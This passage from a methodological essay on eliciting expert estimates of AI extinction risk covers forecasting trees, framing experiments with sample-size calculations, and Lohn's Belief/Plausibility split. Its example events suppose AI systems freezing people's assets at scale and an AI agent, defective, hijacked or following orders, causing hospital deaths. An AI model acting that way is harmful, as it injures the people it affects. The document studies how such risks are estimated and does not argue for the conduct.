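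For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three top generalist forecasters about events that would change their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, then turned the answers into 75 questions. One is whether AI systems will restrict people's rights or access on a large scale by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year.

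Eight top forecasters then estimated how likely these events were and how much each event would change their minds. On average, the questions about 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But even the most informative question McCaslin and colleagues compared scored only about 6% of the maximum, so no single question came close to settling the dispute.

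This study measured how informative the questions were and did not test for category effects. It also relied on people's predictions about their own future opinions, which were unsteady in the adversarial collaboration from the previous section. A tree can also introduce bias, because naming a warning event makes it easier to imagine.

### Training, discussion and feedback

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The discussion step could reveal that one expert counts a hijacked AI agent as an AI disaster while another files it under crime. Like the later rounds of the Delphi study, the discussion is less likely to expose an effect that the whole group shares. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) warns more generally that the results of qualitative elicitation depend heavily on which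 experts are chosen, how the elicitation is designed and how well it is facilitated.

Karger and colleagues want forecasters to practise on simulated worlds before they estimate real risks. They would learn to work with probabilities below 1% and to tell stable systems from ones that can run out of control. This might help people who type 1% when they mean "almost impossible", but Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research shows that skills are hard to transfer from one subject to another.

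Karger and colleagues also propose a way to give quick feedback on questions that may take decades to resolve. Two teams forecast the same event, and each tries to predict the other's median. The teams learn within days how well they did. Karger and colleagues point out that the teams could still agree because they share a misconception. A misleading description could easily produce one if both teams read it, but a researcher could avoid this by giving the teams different descriptions.

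Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also considered using language models to stand in for scarce human experts. Researchers could then try out hundreds of descriptions with little effort. But the models' answers reflect their training data, and a model that changes its estimate when a description includes the word "pandemic" may only be reproducing how people write about pandemics. Researchers could use the results to choose which descriptions to test on people, but they would still need to run those tests.

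The workshop report recommends building several risk models on different assumptions and comparing their results. Agreement is a reason for more confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. A survey could similarly describe the same risk in several ways and publish the estimate for each description. For extinction, ESPAI would then report medians from 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. That range shows only the effect of the wordings tested. It is much narrower than the disagreement among individual researchers and doesn't measure the overall uncertainty about AI.

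Some decisions can stay the same across a wide range of estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that two models may produce different estimates of the yearly damage but identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. If experts rank the safeguards in the same order under every description, a government choosing between them may not need to know which estimate is right.

### The missing experiment

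An experiment on AI experts could use the hospital event from the first section, with its 2030 deadline and threshold of 50 deaths. Every expert would get the same rule for deciding whether the event had happened. For example, a death would count if it occurred within 30 days and an official investigation found that it would not have happened without the agent's actions. The event would count whether the agent was defective, hijacked or following orders.

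All the experts would read the same facts and the same rule, followed by one sentence chosen at random:

| Group | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Some people have written about this danger. |
| Software fault | Some people think of this danger as a kind of software fault. |
| Pandemic | Some people think of this danger as a kind of pandemic. |
| Arms race | Some people think of this danger as a kind of arms race. |

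Each expert would then give a probability and afterwards say which past cases had come to mind and whether a hijacked agent would count. If the groups disagreed about the hijacked agent, they would have been estimating different events despite the common rule.

A single sentence may be too weak to have much effect. A full paragraph about how arms races lead to disaster would be stronger, but it would also contain an argument, so it would need its own comparison group. Starting with the sentence therefore makes sense. The researchers should also tell the experts that the sentence was chosen at random, so that no one takes it as a hint about what the researchers know.

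The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a standardised difference of 0.13, with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the number is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.13² ≈ 930

Four groups would need about 3,700 experts, compared with the 2,778 who answered ESPAI in 2023. If 15% of those invited replied, as in ESPAI, the researchers would need about 25,000 working addresses. Paying each respondent $50 would cost roughly $186,000.

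This calculation is optimistic. Comparing three descriptions with the neutral one gives three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the total to about 5,000 people. Analogies may also have less effect than ESPAI's phrase did, since that phrase named a cause of extinction. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

But a smaller experiment would still be useful. With as many respondents as ESPAI, it could detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, and with 1,000 respondents, a difference of 0.25. The latter would be about 6 percentage points if individual answers varied as much as they did in ESPAI. An experiment with 1,000 respondents could therefore rule out the large effects that would matter most to anyone using the estimates.

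The researchers should decide in advance how to compare the groups. If people who give low answers move from 0.1% to 1%, the average percentage may barely change. Comparing log odds would show the change, but the researchers would need a rule for answers of zero.

### Several scenarios per expert

The experiment would need far fewer people if each expert judged four different events, each with a different description. One expert might read about the hospital event described as a software fault, a water supply failure described as a pandemic, a financial crash described as an arms race, and a railway accident described in neutral terms. Other experts would get other combinations, so that every event appeared equally often with every description.

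Each expert now supplies four answers instead of one. Comparing answers from the same person also removes much of the variation from some people giving higher numbers to everything than others do. The total number of experts needed is about 930 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between one person's answers to different events.

| Design | Correlation between a person's answers | Experts needed in total |
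|---|---|---|
| One event each | – | 3,700 |
| Four events each | 0 | 930 |
| Four events each | 0.3 | 650 |
| Four events each | 0.5 | 465 |
| Four events each | 0.7 | 280 |

Despite the saving, showing each expert several descriptions may hide category effects. An expert who sees "software fault", then "pandemic", then "arms race" may guess the study's purpose and deliberately ignore the descriptions. This would make experts look more consistent than they are when they see only one. Someone who has just read about an arms race may also still have it in mind when judging the next event. Prava and colleagues found that people drift toward their own earlier answers, which would shrink the differences further.

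Putting the events in random order and separating them with unrelated questions would help. The researchers could also analyse everyone's first answer separately, since no earlier description could have influenced it. With 465 experts, however, this would detect only differences of about 0.37 or more, so it could confirm a large effect but not a small one. The analogies may also suit some events better than others. A pandemic may be a natural comparison for a fault that spreads between hospitals but a strange one for a railway accident. The study would therefore average over good and bad analogies, and its result might not apply to other events.

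### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

The person can see three of the six sides, and one has a star while the other two are blank. The evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is therefore 1/6. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance. Someone asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

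An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% among the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. He applies this to the starting estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration. The figures below are one possible interpretation, since nobody asked the participants for this breakdown.

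| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

Here both groups see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they know.

The same questions could show how a category affects an expert. Suppose that after reading the neutral description, an expert answers 1% for, 19% against and 80% ignorance, which gives a probability of 5%. With the arms-race description, the answers become 1%, 9% and 90%, and the probability is 10%. The label has doubled the probability by reducing the weight the expert gives to evidence against the risk, without adding evidence for it. Nobody has tested whether labels work this way, or whether people's answers about evidence are steadier than their probabilities.

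When ignorance is very large, the probability is the ratio of two tiny numbers, so a small change in either can shift it a lot. An expert with 0.1% for and 0.3% against has a probability of 25%, and raising the first figure to 0.2% makes it 40%.

Combining experts' answers is also harder. Lohn considers two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that such formulas can give strange results, that all these numbers are attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

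Giving up the single probability would also make some decisions harder. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth buying if the loss has more than a 1% chance of happening. An official who hears only that the Belief is 0.05% and the Plausibility is 99.85% can't tell whether to buy it. Forecasters would also lose the standard ways of scoring their accuracy. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and, with little extra effort, also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

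### Experts bring their own analogies

Someone could object that none of these methods can remove analogies, because experts will supply their own. An engineer in the neutral group may think of a software fault anyway, and even the phrase "AI agent" suggests something that acts for itself. Categories would then shape the neutral group's answers as much as everyone else's.

The objection is correct, so nobody should treat the neutral estimate as the experts' true belief. The experiment would measure how estimates change when a questionnaire adds a category to whatever the experts already have in mind. That is still worth knowing, because journalists and survey designers often add categories.

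An experiment could also underestimate the effect of adding an analogy to a question if some experts already use that analogy. If half of the experts already think of AI as an arms race, calling it one can change only the other half's answers. The average effect would be half as large, and the experiment would need four times as many people to detect it. A small effect could therefore mean that categories have little influence, or that experts had already adopted the category being tested.

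Asking experts which comparisons they had in mind, after they give a probability, would help to separate these explanations. Asking earlier could prompt them to find a comparison they would not otherwise have used. Researchers could then see whether "arms race" affected mainly the experts who had been thinking of something else. They could also ask the same experts to list other comparisons, rate how well each one fits, and estimate the probability again. If an expert's estimate hardly changes after considering a software fault, a pandemic and an arms race, that is a better reason to trust its stability than an expert's claim to have used no analogy.
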